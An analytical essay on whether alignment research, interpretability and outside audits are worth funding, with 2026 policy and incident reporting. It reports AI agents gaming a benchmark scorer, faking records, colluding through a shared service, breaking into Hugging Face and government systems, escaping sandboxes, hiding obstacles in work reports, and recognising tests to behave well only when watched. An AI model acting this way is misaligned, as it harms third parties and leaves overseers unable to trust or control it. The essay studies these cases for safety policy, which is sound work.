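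### Faults that customers cannot see

The usual reply is that companies pay to fix the faults their customers notice, but an invented citation in a report may go unnoticed for years.

Suppose a legal research tool invents a precedent, and the mistake costs a law firm $10,000. If the firm traces the mistake to the tool one time in ten, and then cancels a contract that would have earned the tool's maker $2,000, each invented precedent costs the maker $200 on average. The maker will spend $150 to prevent one but not $1,000, even though preventing it is worth $10,000 to the firm. A rival whose tool invents fewer precedents won't necessarily win the business, because customers who can't detect invented precedents can't tell which tool produces fewer. If they compare the two on a standard benchmark, the tool that guesses when it is unsure may even score higher.

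A company using the detector from Cundy and Gleave's experiment would face a similar temptation. When the detector was set to flag one honest reply in a thousand, it caught about 68% of lies, near the point at which models began to lie most of the time. At one in a hundred, it caught about 91%. Every false alarm takes up an expensive rater's time, so a company trying to save money will choose the one-in-a-thousand setting. That setting is more likely to produce a model that lies skilfully, and the company's raters won't notice the lies.

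This underinvestment is easy to exaggerate. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and companies did most of the training that lowered them. Large customers can test a product on questions they already know the answers to. People also tend to discover false reports of finished work when they try to use the work, at least if it is software that has to run.

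Still, the argument suggests that outside donors would do most good by paying for tests that expose hidden faults. Once customers can see a fault, every company has a reason to fix it. No single company captures much of that benefit, and one whose own models do badly on a test has a reason not to publish it. Donors who pay for slightly better ways to train honest models, by contrast, are competing with companies that have more staff, more computing power and access to the models themselves. The scoring reform, for example, needs only a few lines of mathematics and a change of a sentence or two to each question, but the people who run the influential leaderboards have to adopt it, and a developer that reduces bluffing before they do will fall in the rankings.

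## Public trust and outside verification

Whether or not a test finds hidden faults, it changes what customers buy only if they believe the result. If alignment is easy, developers will build systems whose aims deserve trust, but a hospital deciding whether to use one has to judge those aims from an advertisement, some test scores, and perhaps a news story about a system that went wrong elsewhere.

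Easy alignment directly helps make AI systems trustworthy, meaning that they do what people rely on them to do. It doesn't directly help with public trust or outside verification. People trust a system if they are willing to rely on it, for good reasons or bad. Outsiders can verify a system if they have no stake in the answer and can get evidence that would look different if the system were unsafe.

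Supporters of hedged research say it provides evidence that a safe system is safe. People who can't tell that a system is safe will put off using it, so its benefits arrive late. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year, but hospitals wait three years before using it. If research persuaded them to start a year earlier, it would save 1,000 lives without making the system any safer. It would save nobody if the hospitals were waiting for another reason, such as cost, if the evidence didn't persuade them, or if something else would have persuaded them just as soon.

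### Distrust and use

The largest recent survey of public trust in AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 83% expected a wide range of benefits from AI (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*).

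Yet 66% used AI regularly, so at least 20% of respondents, or about three in ten regular users, used it without being willing to trust it. Many people also relied on AI output without checking its accuracy (66%) or had made mistakes at work because of AI (56%), and for them more trust might do harm.

So distrust does not stop most people from using AI, at least for tasks they can try out and abandon. It could still slow adoption where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as in medicine or decisions about welfare payments. Casper and Mindermann list trustworthiness as a barrier to adopting AI agents. A survey taken at one time can't show how much sooner people would have adopted AI if they had trusted it more. This one also predates the security incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

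In the 2025 survey, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation. The same group's earlier study, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three quarters of them said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurance mechanisms were in place, such as accuracy monitoring, codes of conduct, independent review boards and certification. It is easy to approve of a safeguard on a list, so the true effect on trust is probably smaller than this figure suggests. These safeguards are mostly institutions, not scientific discoveries, although a certifier needs a reliable way to tell good systems from bad ones.

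Few members of the public could judge the evidence for themselves. About half of respondents in 2025 did not feel they understood AI or when and how people use it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

### Explanations that also sell wrong answers

Experiments on explanations suggest how people respond to information about a system they can't judge. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

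In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues similarly found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. So some information does help people tell right answers from wrong ones, apparently the kind that gives them something to check.

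Simpler models don't necessarily make it easier for people to catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much to look at.

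These experiments tested explanations of individual answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would react to a safety audit. But they suggest that a persuasive presentation can raise trust without making that trust more accurate.

More indiscriminate trust can still be beneficial if the system is usually right. If 90% of a system's answers are right, accepting more of them indiscriminately is beneficial overall unless a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Similarly, if nearly all systems on the market are safe, persuading people to trust them does more good than harm unless the remaining ones are very dangerous.

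Marketing might win public trust as well as research does, which weakens the argument that alignment research is valuable because it builds trust. A company that can win trust with reassuring language has little reason to pay for real evidence, and its less careful competitors can use the same language. Research adds little to public trust if people can't tell that language from evidence.

Research can earn public trust indirectly. Airline passengers fly because they believe competent people have interpreted the aircraft's stress tests, which hardly any passengers could do themselves. Similarly, AI safety research might need to convince only a few hundred specialists, provided everyone else believes the specialists are independent and have seen what they needed to see.

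### What a developer's word leaves out

A regulator needs evidence that can justify delaying a product and survive a challenge in court. It also needs to know that the developer didn't just pick tests its model passes. A business customer can try a model on its own work, but it would have to run a huge number of trials to learn about rare failures, and the developer may change the model afterwards. An insurer wants to know how often failures happen, what they cost, and whether many customers could suffer the same failure at once.

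Rival states have the most difficulty trusting a developer's claim that its system is aligned. They can't sue the developer, and they may not believe auditors from its country. Proof that the system is intent-aligned could reassure them that the other side won't lose control of it by accident, but an aligned weapon would still do what the other side wants. If alignment is easy, states will worry mostly about each other's intentions and capabilities, and checking those requires other methods, such as monitoring large computing centres.

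### Audits by law, by agreement and by invitation

Illinois has the first US law that requires outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

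Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. It has to cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it deals with models that get around oversight inside the company. The auditor also assesses the developer's "internal controls", a term the act doesn't define, as DLA Piper notes.

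An audit like this can catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company can pass by following a weak plan. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes everyday unreliability and any "lawful activity of the federal government", so it leaves out much of the danger from people who control AI legally.

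The public and the state will receive a redacted report. Developers can remove whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

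The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but voluntary. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public".

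The signatories did not decide what would count as passing an audit. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that they named no auditors and set no detailed technical standards for them, and that a company faces no penalty for doing nothing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable. One possible answer is for the government to license auditing organisations, as a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", proposes.

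In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space, and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask for removals in a few categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrow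 reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four organisations in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training.

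| Arrangement | What the outsider has to assess | Whether methods exist |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework, and the state of its internal controls | Mostly yes: auditors already check records, decisions and lines of responsibility in other industries |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Partly: an auditor can plant known bad behaviour and count how much the monitors catch, but nobody has set a pass mark |
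| METR at Anthropic | The company's models, incidents, safety practices and handling of risk | Partly: experts can judge a broad body of evidence, but have no agreed standard |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would be able to tell | Partly: tests can expose such attempts but can't rule them out |
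| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | Partly: assessors can look for gaps, but can't list every behaviour the tests should cover |

Critics have complained more about access than about methods. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds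 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's version will create meaningful oversight.

Access to employees matters because they may know which test the company dropped or which result surprised everyone. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay for evaluators' work. Better interpretability would not settle these disputes, because evaluators need contracts, laws or donors to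 secure access to staff and funding that doesn't come from the developer.

### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Even an evaluator with full access can't assume that a good test result means a model is aligned. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests were partly measuring evaluation awareness.

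A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector to reduce this awareness. A standard way to make one is to collect the model's hidden states on prompts that look like tests and on comparable prompts that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference, **v**, is roughly the direction that stands for "this is a test". While the model works on a new prompt, the experimenter replaces each hidden state **x** with

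**x** − *α***v**

where *α* sets the strength. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) on tests and (1, 1) on ordinary prompts. Then **v** is (2, 0), and with *α* = 1 a hidden state of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). The first number no longer indicates a test, and the second, which carries other information, is unchanged. In a real model the separation is never this clean.

When Lindsey's team subtracted the vector for the model's awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. That rate applies to alignment tests, which put models in situations that tempt them, and not to ordinary conversations. Even in those situations, the true rate may be higher, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness, or lower, because it may also have disturbed the model in other ways. An experimenter can check for such disturbance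 by subtracting random vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

The effect of evaluation awareness on a test is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share *q* of tests. The measured rate is then

(1 − *q*)*r*

Suppose an unsafe model recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 8% of the tests it doesn't recognise. It will then misbehave in only 0.4% of all tests, and a run of 100 will show no misbehaviour about two times in three. A safe model will also show none, whether or not it recognises the tests. Its developer therefore can't prove that it is safe by passing them, because the unsafe model would often pass too.

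The best argument so far for interpretability research, if alignment is easy, is that it lets evaluators suppress a model's awareness of being tested. If the model really is well-behaved, its misbehaviour score should stay near zero under suppression, and that is better evidence than the original score of zero. The method needed only a partial understanding of the model. A sceptic could still object that the suppression might have failed, so the evaluator should first show that the method exposes models that other researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Outside evaluators also need access to the model's hidden states to use the method.

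Methods that don't look inside the model can also help. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or review records of what a model did in real use, where there was no test for it to recognise. But these records cover only what users happened to ask for, and reviewing them raises privacy problems. They also come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### How many clean results are enough?

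Suppose an evaluator solves the problem of awareness and has tests that are a fair sample of real use. Rare failures still take an enormous number of trials to rule out. If a model fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, the evaluator needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* ≈ 3/*r*

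Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. Even then, a service with 10 million conversations a day could have up to ten failures a day. The tests also have to be at least partly repeated when the developer changes the model, so an annual audit may describe a model that customers no longer use.

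A bridge inspector can use the strength of steel to calculate how much weight a bridge will hold, without driving 3 million lorries over it. Ambitious interpretability would be very valuable if it let evaluators do something similar, working out from a model's internal structure that it will not misbehave in untested situations. Nobody can do this for a large model today. Until someone can, interpretability may reduce particular doubts about a test, but it can't replace testing.

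### Liability, insurance and a good record

Most people trust products without understanding them or reading safety research. They know that the products usually work, that manufacturers pay for the damage when one fails, and that insurers charge careless firms more. AI could earn trust in the same way, without anyone looking inside a model.

Insurance works well for small, frequent, unrelated losses. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use an AI system and pays 20 claims of $50,000 in a year, the average cost is $1,000 per firm, and it can set next year's premium without knowing how the system works. Most of the ordinary mistakes that would remain if alignment were easy would cause losses of this kind. But all 1,000 firms may use the same model, so one flaw could produce 1,000 claims, or $50 million, in a single month. A few years without such a flaw would be weak evidence about the chance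 of one. The insurer can cap what it pays, as insurers do with earthquakes, but that leaves customers with the part of the risk they most wanted to cover. Better evidence about shared flaws would let insurers offer more cover.

Liability has a similar limit. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Lawsuits also come after the harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case may make developers more careful and may reveal evidence they would not have published, but customers can't learn from it whether the next model is safe.

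The comparison with other industries also supports inspection more than the objection implies. Mondaq notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies routinely rely on independent testing and audits, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. These industries also have liability and insurance. Their inspectors can work quickly because earlier research showed them what to measure, and much of that research hasn't been done yet for AI.

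Research and a track record differ mainly in how quickly they can give people confidence in a system. Suppose a group of hospitals wants 3 million consultations without a serious failure before it relies on a system fully. At 10,000 consultations a day, with doctors checking the output, this takes 300 days. Research that gave the same confidence before release would save at most those 300 days, and the gain would be smaller than 300 days of full benefit because patients already get part of the benefit during the trial. But if a new model came out every few months, the hospitals might never reach 3 million consultations with any one model, and evidence that carries over between versions would be much more valuable.

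Established companies can point to years of use by millions of customers as evidence that their systems are safe. A new company with an equally safe system has no such record, so it would gain the most from an outside test that buyers trusted, but it is also the least able to pay for developing one.

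## Finding out whether alignment is easy

Developers, like their customers, don't know whether the next model's aims will match their own. If alignment is easy, delaying a model because it might be misaligned only keeps a safe product from people who could use it. Evidence that alignment is easy would let developers drop such precautions, so supporters of hedged research can count that evidence as a benefit in itself. Its value depends on what developers would have done without it.

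### When a reassuring test pays

Take a developer deciding whether to release a model. Releasing it is worth +10 if it is aligned and −100 if it is not, and withholding it is worth 0. If the developer's confidence that the model is aligned is *p*, releasing it is worth on average

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is above 100/110, or about 91%. The developer can also run a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones.

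Without a test, a developer who is 80% confident that the model is aligned would withhold it, because releasing it is worth −12. With the test, the developer releases the model if it passes. The chance that the model is aligned and passes is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which contributes +7.2. The chance that it is misaligned and passes is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which contributes −4. The test is therefore worth 3.2.

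A developer who is 95% confident that the model is aligned would release it without the test, so the test can only change its decision by stopping a release. There is a 9.5% chance that the test stops an aligned model, for an expected loss of 0.95, and a 4% chance that it stops a misaligned one, for an expected gain of 4. The test is worth 3.05, almost the same as before, but now all the benefit comes from stopping a misaligned model.

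| Confidence that the model is aligned | Decision without a test | Contribution from the aligned case | Contribution from the misaligned case | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Withhold | +7.2 | −4 | 3.2 |
| 95% | Release | −0.95 | +4 | 3.05 |
| 99% | Release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer starts out 50% confident, a pass raises its confidence only to 82%, so it still withholds the model. If it starts out 99% confident, a failure lowers its confidence only to about 93%, so it still releases the model. With these numbers, the test can change the decision only if the developer starts out between about 69% and 99% confident.

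If the model is aligned, the test is worth +9 on average to a developer who would have withheld the model without it, and −1 to one who would have released it. So if alignment is easy, testing helps only when the model would otherwise be withheld. People already convinced that alignment is easy gain nothing from evidence that they are right, unless it persuades someone more cautious who can block the release.

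Companies may also be less cautious than the public would like. If a misaligned release does 100 units of damage but the company bears only 30 of them, its break-even confidence falls from 91% to 75%, so a company that is 80% confident releases without a test. If a law or an internal rule requires evidence before release, the default is again to hold the model back. The evidence is then very valuable if alignment is easy, although part of that value comes only from avoiding the delay the rule would otherwise cause.

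### The pauses of 2026

Doubts about alignment and containment delayed OpenAI's work considerably in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, another model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days.

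Later that month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on November 17.

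This precaution had a real downside, and the company took it while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. Users still had the previous Astra, but they waited seven weeks for the improvement.

Caution is also becoming the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model needs before each new stage, and acknowledges that the requirements slow releases. If developers can't proceed without evidence, good evidence that a model is safe saves them time.

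So far, most of the evidence that has let OpenAI resume training has been about whether it can contain its models, not whether they are aligned. Before it resumed on October 1, it set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions and cut frontier training off from the internet. It could do all this without learning whether the models' aims were good, and the same work would also help protect against human intruders.

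OpenAI justifies the lack of internet access as a precaution, given the current state of alignment research, its own monitoring, and internet security. Better evidence of alignment could therefore help to restore access, but might not be enough.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is a doubtful example of good news about alignment proving useful. Its system card, a report that accompanies a new model, says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work. The new model may still be better than GPT-6.1 at this, since the card compares it with the older GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these findings and adds that OpenAI relies on stronger monitoring and other safeguards for the new model. The release therefore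 doesn't show that OpenAI had become confident in the model's aims.

### The case for alignment by default

To judge how often good news would be true, we have to ask whether the evidence suggests that alignment is easy or hard. In late 2025 some alignment researchers argued that intent alignment was basically already happening. Reinforcement learning had made models much more capable, and they also seemed to have become better at doing what developers wanted. The old fear was that so much pressure to score well would instead give them aims of their own.

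Optimists also think that famous examples of bad behaviour prove less than they seem to. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader makes an illegal trade after one colleague tells it about a secret merger and another says that everyone is counting on the model. Optimists think the model reasonably inferred that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when experimenters gave clear instructions for it and fell to nearly 0% when they gave clear instructions against it. Optimists conclude that the model misunderstood its job, and they expect more capable models to misunderstand less often.

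Their explanation is that a model learns from human writing what people consider good, in great detail, before any alignment training begins. That training then only has to point the model towards something it already knows. Human writing contains few convincing examples of a superintelligent villain, so training would have to push very hard to produce one.

Optimists expect this to continue because each model can help people check the next. If the current model is aligned and the next is only slightly more capable, the current model and human supervisors should together catch most problems, and the process can repeat. They also expect developers to have many chances to learn from mistakes, because no new model will be so far ahead that it can take over at once.

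This plan depends on how likely each new model is to stay aligned. If the chance is 98% per model, the chance that ten generations in a row all stay aligned is about 82%. At 99.9% per model, it is 99%. Optimists expect errors to be corrected along the way. If they are, the chances don't multiply like this, and 98% per model would give better than 82% overall.

### Why some researchers expect it to get harder

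A researcher at Anthropic who replied to this case agreed with much of it. He thought current models were quite well aligned and the current level of investment was working. He worried about later models, and he estimated a less than 50% chance of catastrophe from each of the dangers he described.

Human feedback might fail on work that nobody can check. Training on long tasks may also reward a model for gathering resources and avoiding interruption, since both help with almost any such task. The model could come to pursue them for their own sake. Once it had such goals and had worked out that training could change them, it would have a reason to behave well until training ended.

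The Anthropic researcher thinks such a model could sabotage the research that shapes its successor, so that the successor shared its aims, and would not need to seize power itself. Researchers would then lose the usual chance to learn from failure, because the sabotage might look like an ordinary mistake or disappointing result.

Optimists reply that developers could catch this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and by using probes and other models as monitors. The Anthropic researcher doubts that reading the chain of thought would help much, because a model could spoil an experiment by reversing a plus or minus sign without writing down a plan. Another participant answers that a model is far less dangerous if it can do only what needs no written plan, especially if other researchers repeat its experiments.

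The two sides also disagree about whether each generation of models is a bigger step than the last. The Anthropic researcher thinks so, because the length of the tasks models can do and the revenue they bring in have been growing exponentially. His critics point out that a measure can grow exponentially while the chance that a new model beats its predecessor on a given task stays about the same. If the difficulty of supervising a model depends on that chance, supervision isn't getting harder. But nobody has shown which measure tracks that difficulty, so neither is enough to settle the disagreement.

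### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented evidence since that exchange. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

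Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through this service. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. OpenAI had not set up such a check, yet the agents spent the next few days trying to get around it by replacing the target software with an easier version, tampering with their own records, and finding out how the scorer worked.

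Some agents searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On July 11, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release unrelated data. Others developed the attack further, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answer.

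Two details matter most for the dispute about alignment. First, the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it would help the group. Second, about 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes that investigators found were small tests, and whenever agents explained such tampering, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

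Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, pointed to one agent that called the plan malicious and refused to take part.

Wijk and colleagues could answer only some of the questions relevant to alignment. They worked at OpenAI for six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

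Other cases suggest a wider pattern. OpenAI has described a model that kept looking for ways around the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models would stop and return to the user. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, an OpenAI agent researching health spending in June ran into obstacles and gained access to four Australian government systems. The same article says that AISI recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs with OpenAI and Anthropic agents. In the worst cases, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI noted that some of its tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Tribune also reports.

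### How far the incidents should move anyone

An optimist can read the intrusion as a high-stakes bug. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and rewarded success, and they pursued the score in the only way left. Nothing in the report suggests they wanted power or meant to deceive people, and they described their plans openly in their chains of thought, where a monitor could have caught them. On this reading, the agents had a near-miss goal of a kind that also occurs when alignment is easy. The models were also unusual. OpenAI says it never intended to release the one that drove the attack, and Business Standard reports the models ran without their usual guardrails.

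OpenAI can also point to later progress. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is less likely to break security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was also used in the ExploitGym runs.

Pessimists reply that the missing guardrails do not explain much, because the investigators understood that the main model had not been built to show dangerous behaviour or trained only to be helpful. They also reject the comparison with aviation, where engineers made flying safe by fixing one fault after another, because aircraft don't learn to hide their faults from inspectors. Training that rewards success on impossible tasks and penalises only the cheating that developers catch may teach a model to cheat without getting caught. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that the incident was a major warning shot and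 possibly the last one. The agents would have needed only a few more things to threaten people: a longer-lasting goal, more ability, and the realisation that humans could stop them.

The incident clearly damages the optimists' argument that models misbehave when they misread what people want, and stop once they know. Hundreds of these agents knew the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. The incident does less damage to the view that human writing gives models decent values, since the agents' writing showed some ethical hesitation and at least one refused.

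It also suggests why informed people disagree so much. Optimists' evidence comes largely from conversations, in which models are usually helpful and honest. The bad cases come mostly from agents working for long periods on scored tasks. A model can behave differently in the two settings, so years of pleasant conversation are weak evidence about how it will behave as an agent on those tasks.

How much the incident should lower someone's confidence that alignment is easy depends on how much more likely it was if alignment is hard. Someone who was 70% confident should drop to 54% if they think the incident was twice as likely in that case, and to 37% if they think it was four times as likely. An optimist who thinks badly designed tasks would have produced it either way shouldn't change their estimate. A ratio of about two seems reasonable, because bugs happen even if alignment is easy, but one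 would then expect more than a few of the agents that recognised the attack as wrong to refuse. That ratio leaves the question open and puts most developers well below the 91% confidence at which releasing without a test made sense in the example above.

### When the worst case looks like the best

Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios might at first look like the best ones, so good behaviour is limited evidence that alignment is easy. In the pessimistic scenario, models may behave well for now because they gain nothing by misbehaving while people can still check their work and correct them. Only the intermediate scenario reliably produces visible problems along the way.

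Good behaviour can then make both the optimistic and the pessimistic scenario more likely. Suppose someone gives the optimistic scenario a probability of 60%, the intermediate one 30% and the pessimistic one 10%. A new generation of models then behaves well in every test. The chance of this was 90% in the optimistic scenario, 50% in the intermediate one and 90% in the pessimistic one. The updated probabilities are about 69%, 19% and 12%. The optimistic scenario is still six times as likely as the pessimistic one, and that ratio will stay the same however many such tests the models pass.

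For the release decision, the warning means that misaligned models pass more than 20% of the time. The developer with 80% confidence gains 7.2 from aligned models that pass and loses 20*f* if misaligned models pass at a rate *f*. The test becomes worthless to it once *f* reaches 36%, even though 64% of misaligned models would still fail. A model would pass 36% of the time if it recognised about one test in 25 and passed all of those, but failed two-thirds of the rest.

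Recent models appear to recognise far more than that, and they show more signs of it with each release. Mowshowitz quotes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He concludes that similar scores on the alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. This may be too gloomy, since the monitoring tests OpenAI has described for the earlier Astra mostly instructed the model to evade the monitor. But a steady score is weaker evidence of alignment if models are getting better at recognising the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a concession that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

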